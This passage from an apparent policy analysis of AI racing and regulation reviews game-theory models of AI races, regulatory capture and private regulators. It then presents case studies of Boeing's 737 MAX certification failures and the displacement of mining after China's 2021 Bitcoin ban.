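The result about information is the least robust. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race that a weaker competitor sometimes wins by luck. In their model, competitors who learn they are far apart take more care, while those who learn they are close cut corners. The first effect is usually larger, so making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

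Seeing whether a rival has stopped, as distinct from how capable it is, can help firms stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can each permanently stop developing, when further development risks a disaster that would ruin both. If the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop provided the other does. When a firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, there is a limit to how far either will go. When detection is slow, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. The same happens, however good the monitoring, if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Faster detection can also backfire when the firms have moderate trust in each other, because each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

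*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. The firms race if the shared risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. These models weaken the claim that a rival will always press on, at least where both firms agree that the danger is serious and can check on each other, and they strengthen the case for verification.

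Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one careful laboratory can achieve alone. In an illustrative scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario assumes that racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan estimates that a common rule on how much compute each laboratory puts into research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the benefit is much smaller, but its rivals also partly slow down. This is contrary to the displacement argument, on which they would take up the work the careful laboratory gave up. Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is shared.

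Competition can also make firms more careful when customers will pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In the model, these businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit. These findings apply more to faults that buyers can notice, such as toxic output, than to a catastrophe that no customer has yet experienced.

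### When regulating a race helps

Rules can also do harm if cutting corners is not very dangerous. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives *s* times as fast and survives with probability 1 − *p*, so developers as a group do better by being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer also beats safe ones to the prize, so safe conduct spreads only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

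For a short race with a large prize, in which unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the results are as follows:

| Chance of a setback | What developers do | Effect of penalising unsafe work |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Work safely | None, because they already comply |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners, although all would gain from safety | Helps |
| Below 33% | Cut corners, and all gain from the speed | Harms |

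With more than two developers, the middle band grows and the top one disappears, so regulation is useful more often. Developers can be too cautious in a long race, where they earn most of their money along the way, and under the model it is then better to encourage them to take risks. But the model includes only the competing developers' gains. If a disaster would also hurt people outside the race, regulation would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk than those in the table.

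Regulators seldom know which row applies, especially with a new technology. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. In the paper's model, most developers who are willing to sign work safely only if their rival signs too, so a rival who refuses does not gain a slower opponent. This addresses the usual problem with such pledges, which is that they bind only careful developers. In the middle band, the scheme produced more safety than punishment alone, and it suppressed less harmless risk-taking. It requires developers to know who has signed and someone to catch those who break the pledge.

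There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was significant in only some of the statistical models. The researchers looked for these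 patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

### When the prize is larger than the penalty

In Becker's model, a 10 per cent chance of a $600 million penalty, or an expected penalty of $60 million, deters a firm that would save $50 million by evading the rules. If the firm is in a race, and evasion also adds 5 percentage points to its chance of winning a $10 billion prize, evasion is worth another $500 million. The total gain is then $550 million, and the same expected penalty no longer deters the firm.

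A fine of $5.5 billion would again offset the expected gain from cheating at the same rate of detection, but few firms could pay it. Taking away what the firm gained by cheating works better. The last row of the table below uses a 30 per cent chance that the firm would have won the prize if it had complied.

| What happens to a firm that is caught | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
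| It pays $600 million | 92% |
| It pays $600 million and loses the advantage it gained | 50% |
| It pays $600 million and the regulator bars it from the race | 13% |

Exclusion is such a strong penalty because an excluded firm loses more when the prize is larger. But the regulator must catch the firm before the race ends and keep it out, which is difficult if the firm can continue in another country.

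Fear of a disaster gives the firm little extra reason to comply. If cheating raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would cost the firm $3.5 billion, cheating adds $35 million to its expected losses. Everyone else bears the rest of the harm. A careful firm may comply because of this risk, but one that looks only at expected profit will not.

### Capture and how to prove it

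A captured regulator can weaken compliance even when nobody is racing. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry commonly acquires regulation for itself, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). A few firms with a great deal at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Stigler thought that, apart from money, industries most wanted government to protect them from new competitors. One of his examples was the American aviation board, which had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

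Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, made the theory less absolute in 1976. Politicians want votes, and customers vote too, so a regulator that gave an industry everything it asked for would lose support. Peltzman expected regulated prices to settle between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Firms may welcome rules that cost them money if the rules hurt their competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a licence for AI developers costs $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 per cent of it on the licence, while a start-up with a budget of $20 million has to close or find a way around the rule. The large company can gain more from reduced competition than it spends on the licence. Sincere campaigners may support the same rule for other reasons. The R Street Institute, an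 American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory is named after supporters of laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors.

A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, because a good rule may also suit the company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. They also distinguished weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefit without cancelling it, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than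 having no regulation and is therefore the only kind that gives a reason to prefer no rule.

Capture can lead to evasion through how a rule is written or how officials enforce it. A rule written to burden incumbents' rivals lets those rivals save more by moving or cheating, and gives them a respectable reason to resist. The rivals it drives out may be no more careless than the incumbents, in which case the rule would move activity elsewhere without favouring careless developers. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the 2026 campaign to slow AI have warned that government intervention might mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

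Weak enforcement reduces compliance by lowering the chance of detection. If friendly inspectors cut that chance from 10 to 2 per cent, the expected cost of a $600 million penalty falls from $60 million to $12 million, and a firm will break the rule to save $50 million even if it is not racing a competitor. The firms that benefit are the ones the regulator already supervises, as critics have alleged about Boeing and the 737 MAX. A leakage rate would therefore miss the growing danger, because it arises within the regulator's own country.

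### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Dickinson, a law professor, draws on an argument by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. Dickinson adds that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and turn to the industry for guidance, which lets the largest companies shape the rules meant to constrain them. Technology also changes faster than agencies can revise their rules. Dickinson would rely mostly on the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which AI companies did not write.

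Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that even without corruption, officials find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do. But Ball is at least as worried about lobbying by other industries. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies all stand to lose income to AI, and a single regulator would give them all a place to lobby for delay. They might, for instance, demand that a licensed professional review anything an AI produces in their field. Such capture by the AI industry's competitors would slow both careful and careless developers.

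Ball also points out that Congress had left the office that enforces American export controls on AI chips short of money and working with outdated computers. The remedy for this is a larger budget. Poor enforcement lowers the chance of detection just as capture does, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture unless the industry had worked to bring it about.

One answer to these arguments is that capture is a matter of degree, as Peltzman's theory implies, so a partly captured regulator can still prevent accidents. Another is that industry influence can be the reason there are no rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who were mainly concerned that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues governments discuss, and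 ten mentioned influence over academic research. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. If these papers are right, leaving AI to the general law does not avoid capture, because companies may have lobbied for that outcome.

The design of a regulator can also make capture harder. The interview study recommends building technical expertise inside government, funding research independently of the industry, and requiring more transparency about contacts between companies and officials. Officials with the expertise to test a model themselves depend less on its developer's account of it and are more likely to detect a violation.

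### Private regulators that compete

One proposed remedy for capture is to end the government's monopoly on regulation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that governments set the goals, license private regulators, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the goals, while elected governments would keep control of the value judgements. Jack Clark cofounded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

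Ball's version is voluntary. Developers that opt in would submit to a private body that checks their standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from being sued when customers misuse their models. Several such bodies would compete under government supervision. A careless developer could stay out and remain exposed to lawsuits, but that is a weak threat to a firm that has few assets or expects the race to be over before a court can rule.

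Both versions let the company choose who supervises it, which invites a new kind of capture. A private regulator that depends on developers for its income may attract more customers by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and many of the securities with the highest ratings later failed. A developer might also buy its regulator or hire away the regulator's staff.

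How the government pays these regulators makes a large difference. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which a thorough regulator spends 1 unit more on each company than a lax one that detects nothing. If the government pays every regulator 2 units per company, the lax one earns 2 and the thorough one earns 1, so being lax is more profitable. Paying only for violations caught also fails, because companies that fear a thorough regulator behave well, which leaves it with no violations to report and no income. It then stops spending on detection, and the companies go back to breaking the rules.

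Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. In their model, this balances safety against over-regulation better than direct government control does. But the payments work only if the government can discover what a regulator missed, which takes much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply. A developer with enough influence over the government's check could choose the most lenient regulator and expect it to be paid in full.

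## Boeing's 737 MAX and a regulator that delegated its checks

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing developed the aircraft in the United States and needed the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It had not moved anything to escape American rules, so the leakage rate was zero. The aircraft was dangerous because Boeing was hurrying to catch up with a rival and the FAA had left most of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

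### Catching up with Airbus

In December 2010 Europe's Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 airliner with new engines that Airbus said would burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. The fullest account of Boeing's response is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft, and that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old one.

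That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. By the end of August Boeing had commitments from five airlines for 496 re-engined 737s.

One industry analyst estimated that new engines for the 737, a design from the 1960s, would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Airlines would also save money if their 737 pilots could switch to the new version without training in a flight simulator. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually placed 200 firm orders and held options on 191 more, so the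 requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million with this one customer, and at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided whether to require simulator training, Boeing announced that 737 pilots would not need it.

Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from testing of the aircraft's electronics. The next year they rejected an engineer's proposal for a second, computed measure of airspeed, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Competition from Airbus only partly explains these savings, because Boeing could have afforded more testing. The economist William Lazonick, whose research the House committee cites, calculated that the company spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

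### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA must certify an airliner's design before American airlines can use it. The law allows the agency to delegate this work to qualified people outside government. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. Under a programme that became fully operational in 2009, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was supposed to delegate checks of familiar, low-risk designs and have its own engineers check new or safety-critical ones.

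In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office with 42 to 45 staff, about half of them engineers, supervised Boeing's roughly 1,500 authorised representatives. A review team that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

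The representatives were supposed to serve the FAA's interests, but Boeing employed them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unions representing the FAA's engineers and inspectors objected to the agency's approach in February 2017, a month before certification. They argued that expecting a company to always make the right finding against its own financial interest "contradicts human nature".

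### How the software's added power stayed hidden

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

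Within the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group assessed how much training pilots would need. If its officials had regarded MCAS as a powerful new system, they might have required simulator training.

| Date | Events at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although at least four authorised representatives knew. |
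| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. | An authorised representative agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. | Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. |
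| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, and an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. Colleagues discounted both concerns. | The representative did not tell the FAA. |

In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that it expected to take about two hours. Pilots could then fly the 737 MAX without knowing that MCAS existed.

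Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result, and the committee accepted that the representatives had broken no rule by staying silent in some cases. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. Boeing's 2013 plan resembles what Pollman calls categorical arbitrage, because the company sought lighter treatment by relabelling the software. The later concealment was evasion, according to the charge prosecutors brought in 2021. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021) reported their allegation that Boeing had kept essential details of MCAS from the Aircraft Evaluation Group and left them out of manuals and training materials.

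### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record what they had done. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

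That December the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty reading had triggered MCAS four times.

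China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March. American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months, until November 2020, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*.

Between the crashes, the FAA office that supervised Boeing drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The draft found that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulations were at fault, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed.

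### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. According to NewsNation, Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

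The penalty was less than a tenth of the total, and only slightly more than Boeing would have owed Southwest on its firm orders if the FAA had required simulator training. By early 2020, Boeing estimated that the crashes had already cost it nearly $19 billion. That was far more than it had saved, but a large loss does little to deter managers who think a crash is very unlikely.

Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, because the concealment seemed to be the work of particular individuals rather than a company-wide problem, according to PubKGroup. They tried one of them, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

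On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department determined that Boeing had not met its compliance obligations, as ch-aviation reported. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

In May 2025 the department changed course and agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would have no independent monitor (Yamat and Stengle, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 after concluding that precedent did not allow him to refuse. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). He also pointed out that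 Boeing had already signed a confession to every element of the charge, The Texas Lawbook reported.

Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against them in March and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing itself never stood trial. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that payments from a second compensation fund, worth $444.5 million, were about to begin in September. The two funds together come to about $2.7 million for each person who died.

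### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee blamed the FAA's poor oversight on "regulatory capture". Its Republican members called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The term "capture" fits some of the FAA's conduct better than the rest under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires proof of intent.

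The best evidence for capture is that FAA managers twice overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey from 2020, 56 per cent of the FAA's certification staff said the agency was under too much outside influence and that this was affecting safety.

Delegation itself is harder to call capture, because Congress had authorised and encouraged it. In a 2012 law, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The FAA responded by setting up a committee, jointly chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee, and drew on its recommendations when it expanded delegation. Boeing therefore helped shape the policy, but the FAA was also following instructions from Congress. With so few engineers, even an independent agency would have had to delegate much of the work or certify aircraft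 far more slowly.

The officials who set pilot training do not look like captured regulators. In 2014 the FAA was questioning Boeing's assumption that pilots would need no simulator training. If the prosecutors' account is right, the Aircraft Evaluation Group reached the decision Boeing wanted because Boeing had deceived it. Replacing its officials with people less friendly to industry would not have revealed the redesign.

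The case does not support having no regulator either. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, in a country with more than 10 million commercial flights a year. Regulation was not the only reason for that record, but the record is hard to reconcile with what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture.

### What changed afterwards

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it also recommended simulator training for pilots, although it had sold the aircraft on the promise that they would not need it.

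Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve each new authorised representative and can fine managers who interfere with the representatives' work. It must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. The 2024 panel blowout is a poor test of these reforms because it resulted from a manufacturing fault, and the reforms mainly concern design.

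A duty to disclose only works if the manufacturer obeys it, so a regulator also needs to run some tests of its own. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. If the FAA had put pilots in a simulator with a faulty sensor before certification, it could have discovered for itself what Boeing's test pilot found in 2012.

Some of the authorised representatives inside Boeing saw the danger but raised it only with their Boeing colleagues. The review team found that Boeing's procedures made it hard for the representatives to contact the FAA directly. Inspectors who work inside a company, including any evaluators whom governments place in AI companies, need to report directly to the regulator and have jobs that the company does not control.

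## China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Most Bitcoin mining left China within weeks of a crackdown in 2021, whereas Boeing's work stayed within its regulator's reach. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked where the mining went.

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central issuer. Computers known as miners compete to add batches of transactions to its public record. According to *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022), the competition resembles a guessing game in which machines try numbers until one finds a number that fits. The winner collects new bitcoins and transaction fees. In May 2021 about 2.9 million specialised machines were making 160 quintillion guesses a second and drawing about 13 gigawatts of electricity. The rate of guessing is called the hashrate, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a quintillion guesses a second. Like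 AI training, mining needs specialised chips and cheap power, and little else ties it to a place. Mining chips cannot train language models, but mining sites and their power connections can also be used for AI. Mining companies are now switching their power capacity to AI data centres, and one, Hut 8, has AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026).

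Bitcoin's software also makes mining unusually prone to leakage. It adjusts the difficulty of the game so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. When one country shuts down its miners, the game becomes easier for the rest, and the same total reward is split among fewer machines. A national ban therefore raises the earnings of miners in other countries, which gives them a reason to expand.

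### The measures of 2021

Inner Mongolia, a coal-dependent region, banned Bitcoin mining on environmental grounds in March 2021. The national crackdown began on 21 May, when a State Council committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He called for action against Bitcoin mining and trading, as gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021) records. Other provinces, including the mining centres of Sichuan and Xinjiang, issued bans in May and June. One region had opened a platform where the public could report miners, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). In June the central bank summoned banks and payment companies, which promised to cut off money for speculative trading.

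Two national notices followed in September. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) summarises the one on mining, which prohibited new projects and barred power companies from supplying miners. It also added the prevention of new mines to the criteria for assessing how well local governments saved energy. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, issued with nine other bodies, dealt mainly with finance. It prohibited virtual-currency business and required agencies to improve their technology for tracking both trading and mining.

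The September mining notice gave energy use, carbon emissions and mining's small contribution to the economy as reasons for the ban, while the central bank was worried about fraud, money laundering and financial instability. A Bloomberg report in Fortune, *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown* (2021), said officials were also concerned that Bitcoin miners' demand for power was encouraging illegal coal extraction, which endangered lives.

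### How much mining moved

China's share of world mining had been falling well before the ban, as *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed. The figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, where Rauchs worked. Later figures appear in *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of global hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
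|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's recorded share of hashrate was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3 per cent in September, second only to the United States. Total hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, nearly returned to its pre-ban level by the end of the year and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022. Part of the recovery came from Chinese machines that had been moved abroad. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) describes containers of mining equipment arriving at their destinations, mostly in the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada.

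The leakage rate depends heavily on the end date used. China was producing 70.9 EH/s in May 2021, and the Cambridge figures imply that the rest of the world was producing about 90 EH/s. By August, recorded mining in China had fallen to zero and mining elsewhere had risen by about 30 EH/s, a leakage rate of 43 per cent. By January 2022, China was only about 31 EH/s below its May level and the rest of the world was about 58 EH/s above its own, which gives a rate of roughly 185 per cent.

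The ban did not cause all of that later growth. American hashrate rose by two-thirds between January and June 2021, when the crackdown had barely begun. Hashrate also exaggerates growth in electricity use, because newer machines make more guesses for the same power. In *A deep dive into Bitcoin’s environmental impact*, Neumueller (2022) estimated that the network's hashrate rose by 76 per cent between January 2021 and September 2022 while its electricity use fell by 1 per cent. Most of the lost mining almost certainly reappeared within months, but calculating a precise leakage rate would require knowing how fast mining would have grown without the ban.

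### Why the recorded zero was probably false

Most miners join pools, which combine their machines' guesses and share the rewards, and a pool can see each member's internet address. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, four pools reported the share of their hashrate that came from each country, and researchers extrapolated from this sample, about a third of the network, to the whole. The method relies on miners' addresses showing where they are, but a miner who connects through a virtual private network or another proxy appears to be wherever the proxy is. The resulting estimates give Germany and Ireland several per cent of world mining, although the researchers know of no significant mines in either country.

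China's rebound in September was too abrupt to be real, because nobody could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of mining in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners never stopped and at first hid their location with foreign proxies. Distant proxies slow the connection and cost a miner some rewards, so as the fear of enforcement faded, miners would have switched to proxies inside China and reappeared in the data.

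The total hashrate suggests that the shutdown was still real at first. In early July it was 45 per cent lower than in May, when the pools' data placed 44 per cent of mining in China. Machines hidden behind proxies would still have counted towards the total. The recorded figure for mining in China may therefore have been close to the truth in early July and increasingly wrong by late August.

### Dirtier electricity after the move

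Before the ban, many Chinese miners moved with the seasons. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 per cent at the start of the rainy season to 61 per cent at its peak, as miners came for cheap hydropower. In the dry season they went back to regions that burned coal. The ban cut miners off from the hydropower, and many of the machines went to places that relied on gas or coal.

De Vries and colleagues combined the Cambridge map with data on each country's electricity and estimated that renewable sources supplied 41.6 per cent of the network's power on average in 2020 but only 25.1 per cent in August 2021. The share of natural gas roughly doubled to 30.8 per cent. The network's coal power also became dirtier, because Kazakhstan burns high-carbon coal in many inefficient plants. Carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour rose 17 per cent, from 478 to 558 grams.

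This is a measured relative hazard of 1.17, where the harm is carbon dioxide and the unit of activity is a kilowatt-hour. It is an average for the whole network, including mines that had always been in the United States, so the figure for the machines that moved is probably higher. To keep emissions from rising, the ban had to cut the network's electricity use by about 14 per cent. De Vries and colleagues put that use at about 13 gigawatts in May and 13.4 in August, so on their figures the ban failed the backfire test as a global climate measure, at least for a time. The small increase in hazard was enough to raise total emissions because so much of the mining had continued elsewhere.

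The estimate has several weaknesses:

- **The baseline.** China's share was already falling in 2020 and early 2021, so some of the loss of hydropower would have happened without a ban.
- **The season.** August is a single month in the rainy season, and the comparison is with a whole year. Hydropower's share of the network's electricity had swung between 19 and 50 per cent during 2020. Against August 2020 the deterioration would look worse than 17 per cent, and against a dry month it would look milder.
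- **The location of miners.** The calculation uses the map that showed no mining in China. Reassigning the doubtful German and Irish shares raises the estimate to 574 grams. Hidden miners still using Chinese hydropower would lower it, and those using Chinese coal would raise it.
- **The source of power.** The calculation uses national or state averages from 2019. In New York, miners had revived idle fossil-fuel plants, which the state's fairly clean average does not reflect.

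Neumueller, using the same map, found a smaller change. Emissions per kilowatt-hour were 8 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2020, and in January 2022 they were only 3 per cent above the 2020 average. The 2021 figure includes months before the ban, which makes the increase look smaller, and the model leaves out mines that run on waste gas or have their own power supply. Mining companies put the share of sustainable energy at 59.5 per cent, far above Neumueller's estimate of 37.6 per cent. Neumueller still concluded that the ban had worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Both emissions estimates support a relative hazard somewhat above 1, but an error in the map would affect both.

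### Where the miners went next

Kazakhstan's mining peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 then forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. By January the country's hashrate had fallen to 24.8 EH/s, and its share of the world total had dropped by more than a quarter in five months because mining elsewhere was growing faster. A country that attracts displaced activity may therefore restrict it once its drawbacks become obvious.

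Cheap energy was not enough to attract miners. Russia has plenty and borders China, but its hashrate fell by about a third between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge researchers suggest that miners may have been wary of political risk, since the Russian central bank was lobbying for a ban. The United States gained the most. More than half of American mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. De Vries and colleagues estimate that Kentucky, which offered miners tax breaks, became the state with the highest emissions from Bitcoin.

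### Hidden mining in China

Mining also survived inside China. By the end of October 2025 the country had 14 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining, the third-largest share, according to Hashrate Index data reported by Reuters and cited in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). Much of the revival was in Xinjiang, where miners used cheap electricity and spare data-centre capacity. Hashrate Index and Cambridge produce separate estimates, so the difference between Cambridge's 21 per cent and the later 14 per cent is not evidence that hidden mining had declined. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) argued that mining had never entirely left China.

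The whole network had also grown much larger. ChinaTechNews puts total hashrate in late 2025 at about 1,000 EH/s, and 14 per cent of that is 140 EH/s, twice what China produced in the month the crackdown began. Electricity use grew by less, if at all, because machines had become more efficient.

Equipment sales are another way to check for mining in China, and they do not rely on internet addresses. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Some buyers may have shipped the machines abroad, but the increase fits the other evidence of a revival in Chinese mining.

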